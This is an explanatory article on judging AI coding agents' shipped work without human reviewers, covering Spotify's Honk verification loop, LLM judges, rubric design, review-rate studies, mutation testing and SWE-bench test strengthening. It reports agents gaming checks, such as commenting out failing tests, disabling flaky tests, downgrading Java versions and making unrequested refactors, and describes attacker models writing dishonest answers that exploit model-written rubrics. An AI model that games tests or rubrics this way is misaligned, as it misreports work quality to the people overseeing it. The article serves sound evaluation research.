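# Judging AI agents' shipped work without a human reviewer

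## Evaluation loops and the parts they are made of

An evaluation loop is a cycle of producing work, scoring it, and then releasing it or sending it back for another attempt. Whoever runs the loop also uses the scores to guide later work, keeping what scored well and changing what did not. Software teams ran such loops long before language models. A programmer proposed a change, an automated system compiled it and ran the tests, and a colleague read it before it went live. Agents can now write changes faster than colleagues can read them, so many teams rely partly on tests, other language models and measurements after release to decide whether work is good.

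An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a file editor or a terminal, without a person approving each result. Shipped work is output that has taken effect, such as merged code, a reply sent to a customer or a document on a public site, but not a draft in a folder. Working without a human reviewer means nobody checks each item, though people still write the instructions and choose the checks, and they may look at samples. Most of the published evidence comes from programming, where the usual unit of work is the pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project can merge into its code or close.

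### Evaluators and their mistakes

An evaluator is anything that scores the work. It may be a test suite, which runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones. It may be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare work against stated criteria. It may also be an outcome metric, which is measured after release, such as the share of changes that engineers later undo.

All of these measure a proxy for quality, something easier to observe that usually goes along with it. No quick check covers quality itself, because a good change does what its users need and still makes sense to the engineer who opens the file next year. Passing tests are a proxy for correct behaviour. A customer not writing again is a proxy for a solved problem, although some customers who stay silent have given up. All proxies become worse guides to what they were meant to measure once people aim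 at them, a weakness known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

To find out how often an evaluator is wrong, a team needs reference judgements to compare its verdicts with. These usually come from a careful person who had time to study the work. They contain errors too, because reviewers miss defects and disagree with one another. An evaluator's measured accuracy is therefore always its agreement with a particular set of reference judgements.

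An evaluator can pass bad work (a false accept) or fail good work (a false reject). False accepts let bad work reach users, while false rejects waste time and computing. False rejects can also do less visible damage when an agent responds by altering a change that was already sound.

Suppose a company's agent proposes 1,000 changes a month, of which 800 are good, but nobody at the company knows which ones. A perfect evaluator would pass exactly those 800, while a real one passes some bad changes and blocks some good ones. The company sees only how many changes passed. That number could be 800 even if the evaluator made many mistakes, because false accepts and false rejects cancel out in the total.

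### Spotify's background coding agents

Spotify's agent Honk edits code across thousands of software components without direct supervision. Much of its work is maintenance, such as updating every component that uses an outdated library. In December 2025, the third part of *Background Coding Agents*, a series on Spotify's engineering blog, described the loop around the agent.

The engineers ranked the ways a session can fail. If the agent produces no pull request, somebody may have to make the change by hand, which is a minor annoyance. If the pull request fails in continuous integration, the automated system that builds and tests proposed changes, an engineer has to decide whether to rescue half-broken code. They considered the most serious failure to be a pull request that passes continuous integration but behaves wrongly (a false accept by the tests), because such errors are hard to spot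 when a change touches thousands of components.

A session runs as follows.

1. The agent receives a prompt describing the change. It works in an isolated container, where it can read the relevant code, edit files and call a verification tool, and do little else.
2. When the agent calls the tool, a set of verifiers formats, builds and tests the code. The contents of the component determine which verifiers run: a file named pom.xml in the main folder, for instance, activates the verifier for Maven, a build tool for Java. The agent has no view of what the verifiers do or how they do it.
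3. The verifiers return a very short message on success and, on failure, only the most relevant lines of the error output. The agent revises its work and can call the tool again.
4. Once the verifiers have finished, an LLM judge receives the original prompt and the diff, which is the list of lines added and removed, and assesses whether the one answers to the other.
5. All relevant verifiers run once more before the agent opens a pull request. If any of them fails, no pull request appears and the user gets an error message.

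The engineers added the judge because some agents did more than the prompt asked, such as refactoring code nobody had mentioned or switching off flaky tests (tests that sometimes fail for no good reason). Builds and tests are poorly suited to catching this, since a component passes once its failing test is switched off. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic of Spotify, adds that early agents commented out failing tests and moved components back to older versions of Java to get a build through. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because a passing build was used as a proxy for a working change and the agents found ways to pass the build without making the change work.

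Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent then corrected its course in half of those. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had done work outside its instructions. Spotify said it had not yet evaluated the judge itself. Without reference judgements for a sample of sessions, nobody can tell how many of the vetoed changes were bad, or how many bad ones the judge let through. It is also unclear how many of the corrections were real if the evidence for them is that the judge accepted the second attempt.

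In *Office Hours*, an interview published by Anthropic, whose Claude models Honk runs on, Spotify's chief architect Niklas Gustavsson recalled from memory that the judge had raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%. He said his team later removed it because the models had become good enough to do without it. The talk that InfoQ covered also gave another reason, that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes (false rejects).

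Both accounts can be true. When most of an agent's changes are bad, a strict judge catches many of them. As the agent improves, more of the changes the judge blocks are good, even if its strictness stays the same. This plausibly explains what happened at Spotify, but none of these accounts gives a false accept or false reject rate that could confirm it.

The verifiers stayed, and the loop is only as good as they are. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a migration that had to reach about 1,800 data pipelines. Many of the repositories had hardly any tests that ran at build time, so the agent couldn't check its work, and the teams that owned the pipelines tested the changes by hand before merging. Spotify had already learned from an older system that automation depends on good tests. According to its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company has merged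 more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority with no human in the loop. Gustavsson told Anthropic that before automatic merging, teams could be a bit sloppy about tests because they could always read each change themselves. Without that safeguard, the company had to build much better tests.

People still review Honk's own changes. InfoQ reported in March 2026 that the agent had gone from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 in ten days, and that review had become the bottleneck. The remedies under discussion included letting the engineer who drives a migration approve the resulting changes and merging documentation changes automatically.

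### Gate, monitor and target

A team can use one and the same score in three ways, and its errors do different amounts of harm in each.

A score used as a gate determines whether a piece of work is released, as with Spotify's verifiers. In *Agentic Code Quality*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues for many such gates in place of a person reading every change, ranging from unit tests to security policies and limits on code complexity. He still reads code himself, and holds that once the stakes go up, either a person or a set of constraints has to check it. Each false accept at a gate releases a bad change, and each false reject holds back a good one. As long as the agent's work stays much the same from month to month, the error rate in last month's sample is a fair guide to this month's.

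A monitor checks work after release. It can be an outcome metric or a judge that rescores a sample of the released work. Problems it misses last longer, and a false alarm can take someone a few hours to investigate. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* distinguishes between automated evaluation, which verifies that output meets a quality standard, and experiments with real users, which validate that people respond as the team predicted. It takes this distinction from a 2024 work by Schultzberg and Ottens.

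The score becomes a target when somebody changes the agent to raise it. A team may try twenty versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one that scores best, or train the model with the score as its reward. The same error rate then does more harm, because both methods select for high scores, including those that are high by mistake.

Suppose that a judge tends to pass changes that come with a confident description, whether or not the code works. At a gate, this matters only for the few bad changes that happen to have such a description. But if the team optimises the agent's instructions against that judge, any version that produces confident descriptions more often gets a higher score. The team keeps that version, and next month more of the agent's work is of the kind that the judge gets wrong. The judge is as accurate as before on each kind of change, but the mix of changes has shifted,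 so the error rate measured on the old mix no longer applies. False rejects also affect the agent's work, because the optimised agent stops using sound methods that the judge tends to reject. In the invented company, the number of good changes could fall below 800 while the number that pass goes up, and the team would take the rising score for progress.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because the process keeps whatever scores well. The more versions it tries, the more chances it has to come across a mistake the evaluator makes.

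The line between gate and target is blurry. When Spotify's agent gets an error message, it revises and tries again, so it is working towards a pass even within a single session. The pressure to pass is mild compared with that of thousands of training runs. Hiding the verifiers from the agent may reduce it further, although Spotify gave practical reasons for hiding them. The agent doesn't have to deal with the details of each build system, and hiding them saves space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once.

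### How much work ships unread

The best independent evidence on how often agents' code is merged without human review comes from public repositories on GitHub. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the full pull-request history of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the rate of about 14% for pull requests by people.

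The measure is generous, however, because it counts a pull request as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion is the developer who set the agent to work. Averaged across projects, 40.1% of agent pull requests had that developer as their only human reviewer, while 21.5% of human pull requests had comments only from their author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the developer is an independent second reader if the agent is regarded as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is regarded as a tool. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Since tests are used to evaluate other changes, leaving them unreviewed can be riskier than it looks.

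Other counts are higher. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's mark of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and 84% had either no review or only reviews by other agents. People may have looked at the code without leaving a record. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the gap in review rates between the two disappeared, with 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's going unreviewed. The high overall figure therefore depends largely on which projects are counted. The paper also found that about 28% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, so simply counting comments would overstate human scrutiny.

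The most recent figure, and the least reliable, comes from Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which covers 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and the study counts reviewers, while Agarwal's team counted anyone who took part in the discussion, which may explain some of the difference from 12%.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The difference is weak evidence about which reviewers were right, since maintainers may leave the contributions they care least about to AI reviewers.

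Most of the evidence on private companies comes from vendors, who have an interest in finding that verification falls short. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), from a firm that sells engineering analytics, uses records from 22,000 developers. It reports a 31% increase in pull requests merged without any review, but that figure doesn't show how common such merges are. Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, collected 1,149 responses in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), and 48% of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a 2026 survey of software teams by TestMu AI, which sells testing tools. In that survey, 81% had merged AI-generated code that they did not fully understand, 55% reviewed such code by hand, and 41% ran automated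 checks on it before merging. Among teams with an LLM judge, 29% shipped code they did not understand, compared with 15% of teams without one. Having a judge may make people less careful, or teams with more code than they can read may be more likely to install one.

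## Writing down what counts as good

An evaluator needs to be told what a team usually means by "helpful replies" or "clean fixes", which an experienced colleague would already know. Teams usually spell this out in a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, each of which a piece of work either meets or doesn't.

### From failures to criteria

Listing the ways work fails is easier than defining good work. A team can go through rejected changes, complaints and reverts, note what was wrong with each, and turn each recurring fault into a criterion. At Spotify, the list would have included disabled tests and unrequested refactoring.

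People with different backgrounds notice different faults. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues had ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models write criteria for answers to questions in nutrition and mathematics teaching. For advice on breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact listed. One model's criterion was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar, which almost any answer could be said to contain. Overall, the lay users cared most about layout and plain wording, and the models mostly repeated what was already in the prompt.

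Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, which describes a method for repairing rubrics, require each criterion to be atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping.

- An atomic criterion checks one thing. "The reply is polite and gives the right refund date" leaves a judge to decide what to do with a polite reply that gives the wrong date.
- A self-contained criterion includes the facts needed to apply it. "Says that the refund takes up to five working days" is better than "gives the right refund date", because the judge doesn't have to know or guess the date.
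- Criteria that don't overlap avoid counting the same merit twice.

Even a tidy rubric can have gaps. In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only the name of the city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

A yes-or-no verdict has advantages over a mark out of ten. Two judges may mean different things by a 7, and the agent can't learn from a 7 what to fix. The team can also compare verdicts on a single criterion with a person's verdicts to measure the false accept and false reject rates for that criterion. However, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record by how much the work passed or failed. A reply one word over the limit fails just like one that is five times the limit. If the difference matters, the team can set two limits or record the length itself.

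A rubric that lists only what to include favours work that includes a lot, so a rubric also needs criteria for what to leave out. One of the dietitians wrote that weight-loss advice should not include ketogenic diets or intermittent fasting. For a coding agent, an equivalent criterion might be that it doesn't change files unrelated to the task.

### The score

If a rubric has m criteria, the score is

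S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where vᵢ is 1 if the work meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The score runs from 0 to 1. With equal weights, as Yang and colleagues use, it is simply the share of criteria met.

Suppose a customer's new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and she wants her money back. The shop's policy entitles her to a full refund within five working days and lets her keep the kettle. An agent has drafted three possible replies.

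| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a full refund | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Says the shop will act within five working days | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Says she need not return the kettle | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions the cracked lid | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Score with equal weights | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Score with these weights | | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

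A customer asks for a refund on a kettle, and two replies are scored against the same criteria. Reply A sounds a little impersonal. Reply B offers her a new kettle instead of the refund, which is a much worse fault. If the criteria have equal weights, both replies get the same score. Giving more weight to the refund than to tone puts reply A ahead.

Reply C scores highest, but it promises a £20 voucher that the policy doesn't allow. Suppose the shop adds the criterion "promises nothing beyond the policy" with a weight of 2. Reply C then scores 10/12, or about 0.83, still well ahead of reply B. Setting the whole score to zero is safer when a reply has a fault that nothing else can make up for.

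There is no formula for the weights. A practical test is to have somebody rank a few dozen replies without seeing the scores. If the ranking and the scores disagree, a weight is wrong or a criterion is missing.

### Why the criteria cannot all come first

It is hard to finish a rubric before looking at any output. In a study by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), *Who Validates the Validators?*, people trying to write checks for a model's output kept changing their minds about what they wanted.

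The participants were nine industry practitioners with experience building products on language models, recruited through a Twitter post. Each had up to 40 minutes to use EvalGen, a tool for building evaluators, to check the output of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had been told to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence. EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, delete or add to. It then had GPT-4 write several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the versions that agreed best with their marks.

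Shankar and colleagues saw two forms of what they call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a kind of bad output they had not thought of. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had at first marked an output as bad if even one entity was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two also twice mentioned having marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

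Participants could also agree on the wording of a criterion but mean different things by it. All of them wanted no entities with hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore #Nike altogether, while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and so did only what the second wanted. No amount of marking could fix this, because every version of the check used the same interpretation of the criterion.

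Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled on their criteria given a few more hours, because the criteria changed in response to what the model produced, and a new model or prompt produces new kinds of mistakes. A study of nine people doing one short task can't settle the question, but the general finding has independent support. Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria before and after showing people the outputs, and both experts and lay users again added new ones in response to errors and omissions.

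After seeing the outputs, the models mostly wrote criteria describing what the outputs already contained, so a mistake in an output could become a requirement. All three groups, people included, began to ask for features that the answers they had read happened to have, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend involving experts before there is any output, and again afterwards if the budget allows. Lay users can then add criteria for what makes an answer usable, and models can supply basic checks of what the prompt asked for.

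Put together, the two studies suggest the following procedure, although neither tested it as a whole.

1. Somebody who knows the field writes a short list of what the work must and must not contain, before seeing any of it.
2. The team draws a sample of the agent's real output. Someone marks each item as good or bad and writes a sentence on what is wrong with the bad ones. One of Shankar's participants, who had started with the criteria and regretted it, thought everyone should look at 20 examples first. That is a sensible minimum rather than a tested number.
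3. The team turns the reasons into criteria and gives each a weight. Code is better for lengths, formats and forbidden phrases, and an LLM judge for criteria such as tone.
4. Someone applies the draft rubric to the sample, one criterion at a time. Three of the nine participants found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while giving a single mark. Wherever the rubric and the original mark disagree, one of them has to change, and it is often the mark.
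5. The team repeats this with a fresh sample until few new criteria turn up, and starts again when the agent or its task changes. (Keeping a standard steady over months is a separate problem.)

Some evidence suggests that the human part is worth the effort. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system for writing checks, on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which were bad. With criteria chosen by the researchers, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both also failed 39% of the good descriptions, which would be far too many for most gates. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, the two systems performed equally and caught only a third of the bad outputs, so choosing the right criteria doesn't guarantee that the checks for them work.

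### Rubrics written by models

An agent that handles thousands of different tasks may need a rubric for each one, and people can't write them all. The obvious solution is to have a language model write them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a dishonest answer can get a high score under a model-written rubric.

Their benchmark has 169 tasks where the question calls for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to say so. One question calls for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no prevention trials and no such figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task with seven criteria worth 100 points. It gave 15 points for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for answering 0.0% on prevention, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect.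 An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while the honest one scored 36.

In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. An LLM judge then scores this answer and an honest one. Finally, another model checks the attacker's answer against a certificate prepared for the task, which lists what an honest answer must say and which claims are forbidden. A rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

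On a set of 150 tasks, the share of rubrics that attackers exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini, across eleven models. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. For comparison, Qin and colleagues tried a crude rubric that rewarded a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging, whatever the question. Attackers exploited it on 64% of the difficult tasks, and they exploited the rubrics from seven of the eleven models at least as often. This may be because an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make.

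Rubrics built directly from the certificates, with an automatic zero for any forbidden claim, were exploited on none of the 45 tasks. This somewhat overstates how well they work, because the same certificates determined which answers counted as dishonest. It still shows that a rubric can resist these attacks if its author knows in advance which claims to forbid. A general instruction to reward faithfulness to the evidence helped much less. With it, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, and only the drop for Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain.

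The percentages are uncertain because they depend on which model checks the certificates. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping 45 rubrics and the attacks on them fixed, the share exploited rose from 33% to 67% with one replacement and to 76% with another. The rubrics did much better without an attacker. On 18 of the difficult tasks, they had a model write five ordinary answers without seeing the rubric, then picked the one with the highest score. The top-scoring answer was honest on all 13 tasks where at least one answer was, and the other five tasks had no honest answer to pick. A model-written rubric may therefore be good enough for sorting the work of an agent that isn't trying to score well on it, but much less suitable as a target.

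Yang and colleagues use attacks to improve the rubric before anyone relies on it. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a model-written rubric and then repeats two steps. First, an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and harmful. Then a repair model changes the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the change only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

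The test used nine sets of paired answers in which the better answer was already known. On average, rubrics written directly by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the better answer the higher score in 70.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Repair only raised the average number of criteria from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out an actual bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no repair.

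The improvement was smaller for some stronger models. With GLM-5.1, accuracy on the same group of tests rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%. The method also depends on a language model to recognise a serious defect, and that model's mistakes end up in the rubric. Ranking two answers is also easier than deciding whether a single one is good enough to ship. Yang and colleagues also trained models on these rubrics, which creates other problems.

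A team can test a rubric by hand before using it. Someone can spend half an hour trying to write a reply that meets every criterion but that no sensible person would send.

### What a specification leaves out

Some standards are hard to write down even for people who apply them every day. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in API credits and extra money for computing. They knew that reviewers would use the NeurIPS form, which covers quality, clarity, significance and originality. One of each original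 paper's authors then reviewed the agent's attempt.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The personas paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the other paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

The reviewer of the personas paper objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied, trained on a small dataset without justifying its size, and used a measure that might be circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". He also thought the paper added little to earlier work. Both reviewers complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which any script could check.

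The agents had access to AI reviewers throughout, and these found many of the same faults. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing model never accepted a draft. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The main thing missing was therefore a statement of how much each fault mattered. The reviewing model was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. Both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

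Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A further run on the second question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems.

Reviewers who have read hundreds of papers can work with the word "quality" on a review form because they know roughly what a good paper looks like, but the agents lacked that experience. A team could write down some of what those reviewers know, for example by requiring data from real cases or a reason for each choice of dataset, but most of these criteria became obvious only after someone saw a bad paper. Maintainers who reject code that passes every test often have similar reasons, which are hard to list before seeing the code.

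The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues think this may have pushed one agent to present its failed attempts as a negative result. An agent's specification should cover what to do when the agent can't meet the standard, and the rubric should score an honest report of failure above polished work that hides it.

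## Checks that run the work

An executable check, such as a build, a test or a word limit, runs the work or applies a fixed rule to it. These checks are easy to repeat, and the agent's description of its work doesn't affect the result. They also work for more than code. For example, a script can confirm that every link in a document opens, or that the refund promised in a reply matches the order. But a pass only shows that the work behaved as expected in the cases somebody thought to check.

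### The order of the checks

Teams usually run the fastest checks first, because there is no point in spending an hour testing code that doesn't compile.

1. Formatting and building the code shows that it follows the project's mechanical rules and can run at all. A script can also reject a change that touches forbidden files or grows too large.
2. The project's existing tests show whether the change has broken something that used to work, provided somebody wrote a test for it. The gate should run its own copy of these tests, because an agent can edit or switch off the ones in its working folder.
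3. New tests show whether the change does what the task asked.
4. Property-based tests try a general rule on many generated inputs, and so reach cases that nobody listed.
5. Held-back scenarios take the finished software through whole tasks, as a user would. The agent never sees them in advance.

A new test is evidence only if it fails on the old code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The benchmark runs an agent's new tests on the original code and marks them down if they pass. This catches tests that check nothing, but a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that doesn't exist yet.

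The test also has to measure what the task was meant to change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to fix performance problems. Maintainers had merged 57% of them, mostly without giving a reason. When the researchers re-ran rejected fixes, they couldn't reproduce most of the claimed improvements. Ordinary tests check results rather than speed, so a performance fix needs timed runs before and after the change.

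An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites earlier work in which the expected results that language models wrote into tests were right less than half the time. These results often described what the code did instead of what it should have done.

### Rules instead of examples

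An ordinary test gives one input and the expected result. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. The method became popular through QuickCheck, a tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000 for the programming language Haskell.

For a function that calculates refunds, one rule might be that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. Another might be that refunding an order in two parts gives the same total as refunding it at once. The tool will try an order of zero items or a price of a third of a penny, which a person writing examples might not think of. But a function that never refunds anything meets both rules, so a team still needs some ordinary tests with exact answers.

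Language models can suggest the rules. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes Agentic-PBT, a prompt that has a coding agent look for properties in a program's code, comments and documentation, write and run tests for them, and report bugs. The agent reported 984 likely bugs. Its developers reviewed 50 of them, drawn from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest, and judged 28 to be real. That rate is good for finding bugs in old software, but if the tests decided whether work could ship, false alarms at that rate would hold up a lot of sound work. A person should therefore confirm a rule before it can block anything.

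### Planting faults to test the tests

Many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during testing, but a line can run without any test checking its result. Mutation testing measures more directly whether the tests check results. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the code, called a mutant, such as turning a "less than" into a "greater than", and runs the tests again. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them now fails; otherwise it survives.

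The mutation score is

killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) leaves out equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original program.

Suppose that a shop refunds nothing more than 30 days after delivery. Before that, it refunds the price, plus the delivery charge if the item was faulty. A kettle costs £40 and delivery £5, and the function that works out the refund has three tests:

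- a faulty kettle after 5 days gets a refund above zero
- a faulty kettle after 60 days gets nothing
- a sound kettle after 5 days gets £40

Between them, the tests run every line, so coverage is 100%. A tool then plants six faults, one at a time.

| Planted fault | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| Refuses refunds before day 30 instead of after it | yes |
| Pays £1 instead of nothing after the deadline | yes |
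| Refunds delivery for sound items instead of faulty ones | yes |
| Refuses refunds on day 30 itself | no |
| Subtracts the delivery charge instead of adding it | no |
| Writes "more than 30 days" as "31 days or more" | no, but the behaviour is the same |

The sixth mutant is equivalent, so the score is 3/5, or 60%. Adding a test that checks that a faulty kettle gets £45 after exactly 30 days kills both survivors and raises the score to 100%, without changing coverage. The list of survivors is often more useful than the score because each one points to a missing test.

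*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends the method especially for projects where one agent writes both the code and the tests. It names mutmut and cosmic-ray as tools for Python. An agent can also suggest where to insert the faults.

Agents' tests can compare well with people's. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the mean mutation score was 75% for Claude, 65% for Cursor, 55% for Codex and 57% for human authors. Agents scored much lower in *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where they had to write tests from a specification. One agent scored 25.5% with the benchmark's detailed specifications and only 4.0% with the developers' own documentation, which is often brief and incomplete. The two studies planted different faults in different programs, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the drop within *TestSuiteBench* suggests that a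 vague task description weakens an agent's tests as well as its work.

A high mutation score doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch real bugs, which are often less simple than a flipped sign. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* cites research in which the link between mutation score and real faults caught weakened sharply after controlling for the number of tests. The score is therefore better for finding gaps in one project's tests than for comparing projects.

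### How much bad work passes

The most thorough measurements come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a real bug report or request and the code as it was before a person resolved it. The agent's change succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the human solution and breaks no existing tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and applied them to 11,041 changes from the top 30 agents. All these changes had passed the original tests, but the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

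One task was to change how the web framework Django hands a database password to another program. The password has to be text, but a user might set it as a number. The original test used only a text password, so 25 changes passed even though they didn't convert numbers to text.

Yu and colleagues first had a language model write extra tests, including tests for relevant lines that had not run. The model then wrote plausible but wrong solutions that passed all the tests so far, and more tests to reject them. Covering more lines raised the number of tasks with a newly rejected change only from 190 to 198, while adding the tests based on wrong solutions raised it to 251. Of 100 rejected changes that the team read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, such as those that handled the main case but missed an unusual one.

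Strengthening tests can also make them unfair. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the human solution that a correct alternative might lack, and they corrected those tests. Some overly strict tests probably remain. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 90 Django changes, 60 of which the strengthened tests had rejected. They overturned eight of the rejections and found three faulty changes among the 30 that had passed, which left 55 wrong changes. For 32 of these, a language model judged that the original request might not require the behaviour on which the change had failed. One in five therefore probably overstates the share of changes that are wrong by any fair reading of the task, though the sample is too small to give a better figure.

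### What maintainers think of work that passes

A project's maintainers may have reasons to reject a change that works. In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often this happens. It hired four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check how often the tests rejected good work.

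The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. This precaution matters because respondents to the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept changes written by an AI. When a cleanup had passed the automated tests, 86.2% were willing to accept it without asking for more explanation if a person had written it, but only 73.6% if an AI had. The gap was larger for documentation and new tests.

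METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the rejection of work good enough to merge. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore got an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' success rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. The raw gap was 34.9 points. The models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts (56%), so the raw gap implies that maintainers accepted about 38% of the changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. The gap appeared in all three projects, and it was about as large when METR counted any change that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

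Maintainers chose from three main reasons for a rejection.

- Poor code quality meant that the change was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- Breaking other code meant that it damaged something unrelated to the task.
- A core functionality failure meant that it didn't solve the problem or had bugs.

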